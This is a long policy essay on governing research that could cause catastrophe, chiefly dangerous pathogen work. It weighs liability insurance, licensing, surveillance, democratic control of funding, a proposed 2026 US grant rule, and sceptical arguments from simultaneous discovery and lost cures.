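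Suppose a virus project costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, so the expected number of deaths is one. If the government values a statistical life at $10 million, the expected cost to the public is $10 million and the full price of the project is $11 million. Using a weaker strain would add $300,000 to the laboratory's bill but cut the chance of the accident to one in 100 million. The expected public cost would then fall to $100,000 and the full price to $1.4 million. A grant panel that looks only at laboratory costs will find the original version cheaper, but pricing the risk makes the safer version $9.6 million cheaper.

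Farquhar and colleagues propose two ways to collect the money. In one, the law would make laboratories liable for accidents even if they had not been negligent and force them to buy insurance. Liability alone wouldn't be enough, because a university has little to fear from the part of a pandemic's cost that exceeds its assets. An insurer with more money at stake would have reason to estimate the risk carefully and charge laboratories with safer equipment less. The United States did something similar for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell.

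In the other version, a state body would assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly. This would also cover misuse, where insurance works badly because victims would struggle to prove in court that a terrorist had learned his method from a particular paper. However, politicians and scientists could pressure the assessors, who wouldn't lose money by setting the charge too low.

Both have practical problems. Laboratories might hide accidents if reporting them raised their insurance premiums, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest banning such increases. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier working paper by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), recommends larger research budgets to cover the new cost, so that science as a whole doesn't shrink. It leaves open whether the money should stay in one country when the danger is global.

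A deeper problem with insurance is that no insurer could pay for a very large disaster. In the example, a million deaths at $10 million each would cost $10 trillion. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the law may have to cap liability, and expect that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. But a cap of $10 billion would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $10 million to $10,000, and a premium of roughly that size would hardly affect anyone's choice of experiment. They acknowledge that a cap would make regulators essential for the most extreme risks.

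Insurance fails completely for human extinction because nobody would be left to claim, so an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the possibility. A state body could still charge in advance, but it would have to estimate the probability of extinction. Eight billion deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. If the assessor thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the charge is $80 million, and if she thinks it is one in a trillion, the charge is $80,000. I doubt anyone could tell those probabilities apart for a new kind of experiment. In practice, the assessor's guess would decide whether the work went ahead, which makes the charge rather like a licence.

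### Licences, agencies and an international authority

A licensing system would at least make that decision openly. Laboratories would need a permit for certain kinds of work, whoever paid for it, so a company spending only its own money would fall under the same rules as a university with a federal grant. The licensing office could require background checks, training and secure storage, and could stop the work by withdrawing the permit. Bostrom mentions licensing as a way to discourage DIY biology.

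Somebody can escape a licensing system by never applying for a licence, unless the state also controls what he can buy. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals wouldn't need to own the machines. That would cover many of the people who work alone at home, outside any institution. It wouldn't stop a trusted employee of a licensed laboratory from stealing a sample, so Bostrom also wants checks on staff and better protection for whistleblowers.

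It also matters who issues the licences. A ministry that funds virus research has some reason to approve the projects it has already chosen. A national biosafety agency, separate from the funders, wouldn't have this conflict. If the law allowed it, the agency could inspect without notice, investigate accidents and order any laboratory in the country to stop. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would create an independent board, but the board would cover only federally funded research.

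A national agency would still struggle to control its own government's secret work, because officials who answer to a president can't easily close the president's weapons laboratory. It also has no authority abroad. Bostrom and colleagues observe that national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, since whichever nation is most optimistic about a project will probably allow it. Farquhar and colleagues are less worried about research moving to such countries, because many scientists want to stay at the best laboratories. That may be true of ambitious academics, but a company or a weapons programme can build a good laboratory of its own.

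Only an international authority could cover both foreign laboratories and government weapons programmes. Bostrom imagines one that could order states to dismantle their weapons, inspect as intrusively as necessary, and compel a government to police its own citizens. It would need the states' consent or the power to force them. The states that most want a weapon have the most reason to refuse, and each could block a treaty that required every signature. Bostrom points out that the superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war was a real danger, yet achieved only limited disarmament.

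National agencies could do much to prevent accidents without a world authority. If the countries with the most high-risk laboratories each had a strong agency, most of the dangerous work would be subject to inspection. An international body is most needed to control state weapons programmes, but it would also be hardest to create for that purpose.

### Surveillance and abuse of power

Many people will fear such control more than the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. Bostrom himself says that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. If a bad ideology took over a world government, there might be no rival state left to show an alternative. Such a tyranny might never end, so it could itself count as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

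The transition to binding outside control could also be dangerous. According to Perkins (1994), Russell hoped in the first years after the Second World War that the United States, then the only nuclear power, would threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted world government or international control of atomic energy. Such a threat, though meant to prevent nuclear war, might well have started one. *Russell's view of life without world government* reports that he backed away from the idea of using force once the Soviets had the bomb, and looked increasingly to the United Nations.

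One possible compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom thinks this might be necessary because a dangerous discovery could spread within days, while the system would take years to build. He concedes that it would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. He hopes the system could be designed so that several independent parties must consent before anyone sees the data, but says more study is needed to know whether this would work in practice. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. That is possible, but its builders can't bind the government that inherits it.

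These objections are much weaker against modest forms of control. The case for watching everyone depends on a weapon that almost anybody could make from ordinary materials. As long as making a dangerous pathogen takes specialised equipment and supplies, a state can watch laboratories and suppliers instead of whole populations. Licences and inspections can still go wrong, for example if officials use them to punish critics or hide behind secrecy. Howard Morland, who wrote about the hydrogen bomb for an American magazine in 1979, argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. A biosafety agency could reduce that danger by publishing the reasons for its decisions when it is safe to do so and letting researchers appeal to a court.

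Bostrom would accept such measures as a sensible start, but he warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers and may not work for long. If the necessary tools become cheap and common, inspecting laboratories will no longer be enough, and governments will have to choose between much more intrusive surveillance and a risk they can't control. It isn't obvious that they should choose surveillance.

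## The view that funders and purposes come first

A licensing office can refuse a dangerous experiment, but usually only after someone has decided to fund it. People who put funders first think this earlier decision matters more. If the only money for virology came from a ministry that wanted weapons, most virologists would end up working on weapons, however good the inspectors were. On this view, the way to reduce extreme technological risk is to change who chooses the research questions and for what purpose.

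### Bernal and planned science

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, made this case in his book *The Social Function of Science*, published in January 1939. He complained that the First World War and the economic crisis had shown how easily science could serve "destructive and wasteful purposes" (passage reproduced on BEEP's University of Bristol web page, *A history of violence?*).

Bernal (1938), in an essay also called *The Social Function of Science*, argued that hunger, disease and war continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought that science practised without awareness of its social role would become a "helpless tool" of forces opposed to progress. So a scientist who follows every safety rule but never asks who wants her results could still do great harm. He also counted neglected research as a harm. An example would be a vaccine that nobody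 funds because the people who need it are poor.

Bernal's remedy was planning. A reviewer of his later work, writing in The Spectator in 1949, summarised him as saying that research could be free and efficient only if it was planned democratically and, to some degree, centrally. He didn't think this meant ordering scientists about, since they already cooperated willingly and took one another's advice. The chemist Michael Polanyi replied that nobody could plan discovery.

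For preventing catastrophe, the bigger difficulty is that planners have purposes of their own. According to Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020), Bernal himself proposed in 1937 to reorganise and fund British science for the coming war. He had good reason to, given who the enemy was, but most people who direct scientists towards weapons believe they do too. Bernal thought that science could not fully serve humanity under capitalism, but the Soviet Union, whose planning he admired, built thousands of nuclear warheads and a vast secret biological weapons programme after abolishing capitalism.

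### Well-ordered science

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a more careful account of who should choose research questions. There are endless truths and most aren't worth pursuing, so scientists have to select. Which questions are significant depends partly on what people need and are curious about. Every research agenda therefore reflects values, and Kitcher asks whose values they should be.

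Philip Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda, methods and uses match what an ideal group of citizens would choose after proper discussion. These citizens represent the range of outlooks in their society. They first learn what scientists already know, which questions are open, and what answering them might lead to. Then they hear about one another's needs and revise their preferences, so that a healthy person might come to care more about a rare disease. They agree on a list of the outcomes they want. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those outcomes, and the citizens settle on a budget and an agenda, by vote if necessary. They also decide which methods are morally unacceptable and how society should apply the results.

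Suppose a virologist applies for influenza funding to make a bird virus more transmissible in order to study it. A biosafety committee would ask whether her laboratory was secure enough. Kitcher's citizens would start with what they wanted, presumably fewer deaths in the next pandemic, and ask whether better ventilation, disease surveillance or a broader vaccine would achieve more for the same money. If so, they wouldn't fund her experiment, even if her laboratory was secure.

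They could also rule out research that would wrong somebody, even if it was scientifically interesting. Kitcher's main example was research into whether some races or sexes are naturally less able. If prejudice makes people too ready to believe such claims, and the people they describe are already badly off, he thought scientists could have a duty not to investigate. But he opposed a legal ban, because many people would conclude that officials were hiding the truth. This worry seems weaker for pathogens, since people don't take a ban on a virus experiment as evidence that a forbidden opinion is correct.

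Kitcher offers this ideal discussion as a standard for judging real institutions, and doesn't expect anybody to hold it. He rejects both a simple vote on what people already want and leaving the choice to scientists. But it is hard to know what the ideal citizens would have chosen. They would get their estimates from experts, and the leading expert on a dangerous virus is often someone who wants to study it. The 2001 version also concerns a single society, though a pandemic would kill people everywhere. Kitcher later widened the discussion to include all human points of view, which is fairer but even further from anything a funding agency could organise.

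Citizens also can't reject a danger that nobody foresees. The Australian researchers who accidentally made mousepox deadlier were trying to make mice infertile for pest control. Well-informed citizens might have been happy to fund that work.

### Who pays, and how it could matter

Most research money comes from business. According to National Science Foundation statistics, companies funded about three quarters of American research and development in 2022, and the federal government a little under a fifth. The government funds a much larger share of basic research. The sociologist of science Brian Wynne (2025) reports in *How Has Science come to be Recognised and Institutionalised* that British government funding in 2020 was little more than a tenth of private industry's, though such ratios depend on whether one counts public money that passes through research councils.

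Sundaram writes that business and the military "dominate as funders and performers of research". Her source for the military is a 2015 report on synthetic biology in the United States, and her claim fits that field better than it fits science as a whole. The Defense Department accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of federal research and development, which is less than a tenth of the American total. But that share is an average across all fields, and a military funder may matter a great deal in the few that could cause a catastrophe.

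Sundaram also reports that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, gives over £8.5 million to more than 50 universities. The Big Bang, one of the country's biggest science fairs, gets most of its sponsorship from weapons companies. Her source is a 2019 report by the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility. The funding averages about £170,000 per university, which is far too little to control a university but could be most of a small research group's budget.

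Money could affect the danger most directly through the choice of research topics. Wynne argues that early funding decisions limit which innovations are possible later, even though research still produces surprises. He gives the example of seed and pesticide companies that invest more in extending their patents than in improving crops. If something similar happened in pandemic research, funders might favor a drug they could sell over cleaner indoor air, which nobody can patent.

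Dependence on a funder still matters after the research topic is chosen. A professor whose staff are paid from one sponsor's grants has a reason not to tell a newspaper that the sponsor's project is reckless. She may also come to judge the project less risky than she otherwise would. If she had several sponsors, she could lose one and still pay her staff.

Funders can also demand secrecy. The Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff notes in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that regulators often leave safety testing to the manufacturer, exempt trade secrets from disclosure, and lack the resources to inspect many industrial laboratories. Regulators discovered how little they knew about the long-term effects of chemicals such as dioxin only after people had been exposed to them. But secrecy isn't always worse than openness, because a military laboratory that hides a dangerous method from its critics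 also hides it from terrorists.

Ownership of the results can likewise reduce or increase the danger. A company with exclusive rights can refuse to let others use a dangerous technique, but it has a reason to sell the technique widely, and a patent application normally makes the method public. Competition to own a result first also encourages speed. A start-up that will run out of money in six months, or a ministry that thinks an enemy is ahead, will find it harder to wait for a safety study.

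Most of these arguments are plausible, but the effects they describe haven't been measured, and some could also support the opposite conclusion. The argument about topics is probably the strongest, because an experiment that nobody funds generally doesn't happen. But a funder has much less power to prevent an experiment if someone else is willing to pay for it.

### Technologies of humility

Jasanoff traces the American way of choosing research topics to Vannevar Bush, the engineer and presidential adviser whose 1945 report shaped postwar science policy. Under what was later called the social contract for science, the government paid and scientists chose their own aims. In return, the public would get discoveries, inventions and trained workers. Scientists checked quality through peer review, in which other experts in the field judge proposals and papers. By the 1980s, fraud scandals and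 researchers' commercial interests had weakened confidence in the arrangement.

She argues that governments rely too much on "technologies of hubris", her term for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Analysts who use them concentrate on dangers they can measure and can easily mistake a rigorous answer for a complete one. For example, toxicologists kept refining tests of single chemicals, although people are exposed to many at once. The methods also hide value judgements inside technical work, where most citizens can't challenge them.

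Jasanoff would add "technologies of humility", habits of asking what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know. Asking what a proposed virus experiment is for leads people to consider alternatives that a risk assessment would leave out. Asking who will be hurt draws attention to people with no hospital nearby, who may die in an outbreak that others would survive. Asking who benefits might reveal that these same people couldn't afford the resulting vaccine. Asking how anyone can know reminds people that experts can disagree even about why a past accident happened, so citizens should hear several explanations.

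Jasanoff wants citizens involved from the start of research and development. She acknowledges that people may lack the time or expertise to take part, or may be consulted only after the important choices are made. Openness can also inflame a dispute, because each side picks apart the other's evidence. She calls her own proposals untested, and she doesn't say who should decide if citizens still disagree. Her questions would improve a funding decision mainly by making it harder to ignore the people it endangers.

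### Who defines extreme risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) applied the same suspicion to the people who study catastrophe and listed where the field's money came from. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. It had also given more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked.

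They think a narrow set of values came with this money. In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk reflects this approach because it includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

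This affects which remedies researchers take seriously, because those who consider giving up advanced technology a catastrophe will be reluctant to stop its development. Cremer and Kemp say that scholars instead favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection comes first. They ask how anyone could identify the dangerous ones decades ahead, and why such precise control would be easier than a ban. As evidence that bans can work, they cite weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. But governments may have found the weapon easy to give up because it wasn't very useful.

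Cremer and Kemp want researchers to have more varied backgrounds and values, and want citizens' assemblies to examine policies before governments adopt them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less inclined to go to war, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons. They also rely on theoretical work by Hong and Page in which diverse problem-solvers outperform more able but similar ones. None of this evidence directly tests whether an assembly would judge an unfamiliar pathogen experiment well. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think citizens have been far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

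In an online post, Cremer (2021) wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Many of these funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Funders replied under the post that the fear was unfounded. The philosopher William MacAskill offered to help pay for further criticism, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors didn't speak for it. These assurances count for something, but scholars who had kept quiet beforehand could only guess what funders would do, and people who depend on a funder can be silenced by that uncertainty even if the funder never threatens anyone.

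One commenter found the paper poorly argued and too broad, and complained that it left out the existing case for differential technological development. It also didn't discuss how to include future generations in a democratic process, the commenter objected, though they have the most to lose from extinction and can't vote. Another reply was that a small field doesn't need to mirror world opinion, because people who care unusually strongly about the far future will naturally specialise in it, and ordinary politics can restrain them when they propose laws. This is a reasonable defence of their research, but a weaker one if their advice reaches ministers directly, as Cremer and Kemp say it already does in Britain.

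### When public control becomes political control

In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a rule that would give the public's representatives much more control over research, in a form that many scientists considered a disaster. The White House budget office and 41 federal grant-making agencies and offices published the draft on 29 May, according to Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). It followed an August 2025 executive order that told political appointees to check that grants matched their agency's priorities, as Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* explains.

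Rules proposed by the White House would give political appointees the final say on research grants, according to Vergano (2026) in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*. Agencies would also gain much wider power to end grants early, according to the legal summary *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* (2026). The rules would forbid grant recipients from collaborating with certain foreign entities and from activities related to diversity programmes or "gender ideology", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). They would also limit what recipients could spend on publications and conferences.

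The Council of Graduate Schools' *Understanding the OMB's Proposed Rule on Guidance for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) quotes officials as saying they wanted to improve "transparency, accountability, and oversight" of taxpayers' money. Anyone who thinks the public should choose the purposes of research has to take that aim seriously, because voters elect the president who chooses the appointees, but nobody elects peer reviewers. Even the Federation of American Scientists, in *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026), concedes that the current system concentrates grants among large, well-connected institutions and that its reviews are slow and risk-averse.

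The rule attracted nearly half a million public comments, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). A physicist interviewed in Song's *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026) had helped discover the Higgs boson and thought such a rule would have stifled that work. *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argued that the rule would violate rulemaking laws and Americans' constitutional rights. In December, experts were still warning that the rule would undercut peer review, according to McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026).

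Jasanoff described a smaller case of politicians using accountability against research they disliked. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a last-minute clause to a spending bill that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate aim was to get the data behind a Harvard study that had helped justify strict limits on air pollution. The Soviet authorities did much worse in 1948, when they suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko. Bernal, the champion of democratic planning, defended them.

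The American rule isn't specifically about dangerous research, and it could raise or lower extreme risk. An appointee could refuse a reckless virus experiment that other virologists had approved, but could also cancel a disease surveillance project because its director had criticised the president, or approve a dangerous project that reviewers disliked. If agencies can end grants whenever they like, scientists will also be more reluctant to report a danger that embarrasses the government.

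Kitcher's standard helps explain what is wrong with the rule. His citizens include people who lost the election, they learn about the science before choosing, and they explain themselves to one another. An appointee's decision doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. But peer review also fails the standard, because it leaves the choice to scientists with similar training and interests. People who want the public to choose therefore can't simply defend the old arrangement.

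### Safeguards

Some opponents of the rule want the law to keep politicians out of decisions on individual grants. In November, the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) and 70 other organisations asked Congress for a lasting ban on the rule, which had been blocked by a spending measure that funded research programmes only until 11 December. The organisations also asked Congress to keep political appointees from controlling grants or "binding oversight decisions" at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. This would protect honest reviewers, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that a biosafety agency separate from the funders would avoid.

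A government could instead have elected politicians set broad aims and budgets in public, scientists judge which proposals are sound, and a separate body decide which are too dangerous. Citizens' assemblies could advise on the aims. A minister could then spend more on vaccines than on virus enhancement, but could not punish a particular professor.

Cremer's proposals for private philanthropy rely on having more than one source of money. She wants to break up the big funding bodies, make them publish how they decide, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work and give people lower down more say over grants. Large donors would have to agree to most of this, and it isn't clear why they would give money to people who don't share their aims. More funders would also make it easier for a dangerous project to find one willing to support it, which is the unilateralist's curse again. The funders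 would therefore need a common rule about what none of them may fund.

Sundaram asks for less. She wants both professional bodies and universities to disclose arms and fossil fuel money. She also calls for strong ethical safeguards and wants scientists to be choosier about whose money they take. Wynne points to Norway's Gene Technology Act, which he says is the only law that covers an innovation's purposes, benefits and alternatives as well as its risks.

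A company that spends its own money is harder to influence. Jasanoff notes that public participation schemes usually leave out the decisions companies make at the design stage. In the late 1990s, campaigners did force Monsanto to back away from a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting it. They succeeded because they heard about the technology years before it was ready for sale, which would not have happened if the company had kept it secret.

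## The view that research governance changes little, or does harm

People who want more responsible scientists, stronger regulators or wiser funders all assume that changing how research is run changes which dangers the world faces. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons, which people often conflate. One is that discoveries are inevitable, so if one group abstains, another will do the same work. The other is that restrictions do harm, because they also delay the cures and defences that people will need.

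The argument that research governance changes little is hard to reconcile with the argument that it does harm. If somebody else always makes the discovery, then a rule that stops one virologist doesn't deprive the world of a vaccine, because somebody else will develop it. A sceptic who holds both views has to explain why rules would block useful work but not dangerous work.

### Simultaneous discovery

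The evidence for inevitability comes mainly from discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such discoveries. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. One of their examples, repeated in The Technium, is the discovery of sunspots in 1611 by four men in four countries. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

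In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and later scientists found the same things without having seen his work. On this view, a discovery that seems to be one person's alone is what the historian Brooke calls a "forestalled" multiple, because a rival would have made it too but stopped on hearing that it had been made.

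Lists like these have a serious selection problem, because they can't include discoveries that only one person would ever have made, or those that nobody made. Merton (1963) admitted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians usually know who succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He was arguing against funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying only one or two teams to work on each problem. He warned that if they cut the number of teams far enough, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for a while. This suggests that funders might be able to delay a dangerous discovery by paying fewer teams to work on it.

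Estimates of the rate of simultaneous discovery are much lower than the lists suggest. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat scientists to the result in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every solved protein structure, the figure is 2.9%. For American patents, it is about 0.02%.

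Clancy uses these figures to estimate what happens when a scientist abandons an idea. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. But ideas that look important attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is only 12%.

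The Cold War is a rough test, because it kept two large scientific communities partly apart. Soviet mathematicians developed some subfields far more than Americans did. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked specifically at breakthroughs. From over 40 million articles, they picked 12,564 that had at least 100 citations and seemed to have displaced earlier work, judging by whether later papers tended to cite the article without also citing its references. They counted articles that displaced the same predecessor as a multiple discovery. They found more large clusters of these articles than Merton's statistical model predicts, and concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable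 under the right intellectual conditions, although funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

But two papers that displace the same predecessor may not report the same discovery, or may not be independent. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 model of DNA with the work of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

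Clancy's point about importance matters most for dangerous research. A weapon whose value any defence ministry can see will attract many teams, so one team's refusal to work on it may hardly matter. Others are least likely to rediscover ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The deadlier mousepox virus may have been an example. If its makers had never done the experiment, others might not have done it for a long time. But its makers didn't foresee the danger, so they had no reason to hold back.

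### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if funders neglect one of these capabilities, someone may still reach it by an indirect route, or better instruments may make it achievable with very little effort.

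Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. His Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, because there are so many possible designs. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting because he thinks the important question is whether people can get the significant capabilities that somebody wants.

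A bigger limitation is that the conjecture has no timeline. Charles Babbage imagined a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it only in 1991, though the workshops of his own day could probably have made the parts. Governance that delayed a weapon of mass destruction by 170 years would be an enormous success, even if the conjecture were true. Bostrom also points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

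### A model of competing teams

How much one group can delay a discovery by withdrawing depends on its share of the field's capacity. Suppose five teams are pursuing the same discovery, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 0.1 per year. If they work independently, their combined rate is 0.5 per year and the average wait for the first success is 1/0.5, or 2 years. If one team leaves, the rate falls to 0.4 and the average wait rises to 2.5 years, a delay of six months.

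The refusal delays the discovery by six months on average, but most of the time it causes no delay. The team had a one in five chance of being first, so four times out of five another team would have made the discovery on the same day anyway. In the remaining case, the world waits a further 2.5 years on average, and a fifth of that is six months.

Now suppose that one team has half the field's capacity, with a rate of 0.25, and several smaller teams share the other half. The wait is still 2 years when everyone is working, but if the large team leaves, it becomes 4. In general, if a group with a share *s* of the capacity leaves, the average wait changes from *T* to

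*T* / (1 − *s*)

If a group with a fifth of the capacity abstains, the wait grows by a quarter, but if the group has nine tenths, the wait becomes ten times as long. So who abstains matters much more where capacity is concentrated. This fits Merton's view that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists. The others would make the same discoveries without him, but perhaps much later.

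Sceptics can still argue that losing one team makes little difference in the long run. With all the teams at work, the chance of a discovery within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 10), or over 99%. Without the team that has half the capacity, the chance is about 92%.

The model leaves out several factors. Real teams read one another's papers, so a team that leaves also deprives its rivals of its results and lengthens the delay, while better and cheaper tools shorten it. Other teams may follow the departing team's example, or hire its staff and take over its funding. The unilateralist's curse also suggests that those who carry on will tend to be the most optimistic about the risks.

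The model also ignores how carefully each team works, which affects the risk of an accident even if the discovery is inevitable. Five teams take 2 years on average and four teams take 2.5, so the discovery requires an average of ten team-years of work either way. If every team-year carries the same chance of a leak and the work ends with the discovery, one team's departure doesn't reduce the total risk, because the remaining teams do the work instead. But if some teams are more careful than others, the risk rises when the most careful team leaves and falls when the most careless one does.

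### Polanyi's republic of science

Michael Polanyi, the chemist who opposed Bernal's planned science, thought steering research would wreck it. Beddelem traces Polanyi's political involvement to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that comprehensive planning was compatible with limited academic freedom.

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) asks the reader to imagine several helpers who must finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as soon as possible. Giving each helper an equal share of the pieces to work on alone would fail, because few of the pieces in any one share would fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the openings that other people's pieces create. If one person directed every move, the group would be no faster than that person alone.

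Polanyi argued that scientists cooperate in the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. No one understands more than a tiny fraction of science, but each scientist can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements keep standards similar across science. A central planner cannot replace this dispersed knowledge. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill", and he called the aim of guiding it towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

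He gave an example from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. If two well-informed men couldn't foresee that, a committee is unlikely to do much better with research that is still decades from any use.

However, Polanyi's argument is about how to make science advance as fast as possible, and helpers who work freely on his puzzle will finish the dangerous parts sooner too. Forbidding one experiment is also very different from directing everyone's work. Helpers told to leave one corner of the puzzle alone could still choose all their other moves. They would lose whatever that corner would have revealed, but the rest of their work would continue.

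Polanyi's free scientists also restrain one another quite strictly. Editors, referees and appointment committees keep out work they consider implausible or unimportant, and he approved of this. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension in his thought between science as a traditional community and science as a marketplace. A community that already rejects unimportant papers could presumably learn to reject dangerous experiments too, but scientists competing in a marketplace would have less reason to. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating. For dangerous research, a moderate version might have officials set limits and let scientists choose problems within them.

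### Lost cures and defences

A restriction that leaves most of science alone can still cause deaths. If a rule delays a vaccine by six months, and the vaccine would save 100,000 people a year, 50,000 more people die. To offset those deaths in expectation, the rule would have to remove a 1 in 200 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Some rules might easily do that, but a rule that mostly restricts harmless experiments wouldn't.

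People may also notice the dangers of a technology more than the dangers of doing without it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares nuclear power with coal. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and experts project that about 4,000 more will die early from cancer. Respiratory illness from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. So a country that burns coal because it fears a reactor accident may well lose more people than the accident would have killed. This reasoning applies less well to pathogens, because a virus can spread around the world in a way that a damaged reactor can't.

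Bans also affect some people more than others. Sandberg observes that they restrain research more than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly, try to obey the law and depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. For example, prohibiting recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research into their use, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and ways to make them. If something similar happened in biology, both sceptical arguments could be true, because a rule might stop a scientist from developing an antidote without stopping someone who wants the poison.

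Sandberg finds that bans can still succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. In 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. American export controls on encryption largely failed in the same decade because code is easy to copy. He adds that no ban he looked at was fully effective. This is a serious problem if one breach could kill millions, but a much smaller one if the aim is to make a danger rarer or delay it.

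### Regulating uses and building resilience

Many sceptics would rather regulate what people do with a technology than the research behind it. Scientists could then study a technique freely, and the law would apply when somebody sold a product or released an organism. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the safety of civil aviation and nuclear power partly to rules of this kind. Engineers built in several layers of protection, and competent organisations ran a fairly small number of standardised or closely watched systems. But a laboratory leak can happen during research, before rules on use apply, and a government that wants a biological weapon won't enforce those rules against itself.

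Another alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand a disaster whatever its cause. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, whom Bostrom quotes in *The Future of Humanity*, argue that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt, but not accurate prediction. For pandemics, this might mean disease surveillance, stockpiles of medicine and cleaner indoor air. These would help whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory or a terrorist, so nobody would need to know in advance who would cause the outbreak.

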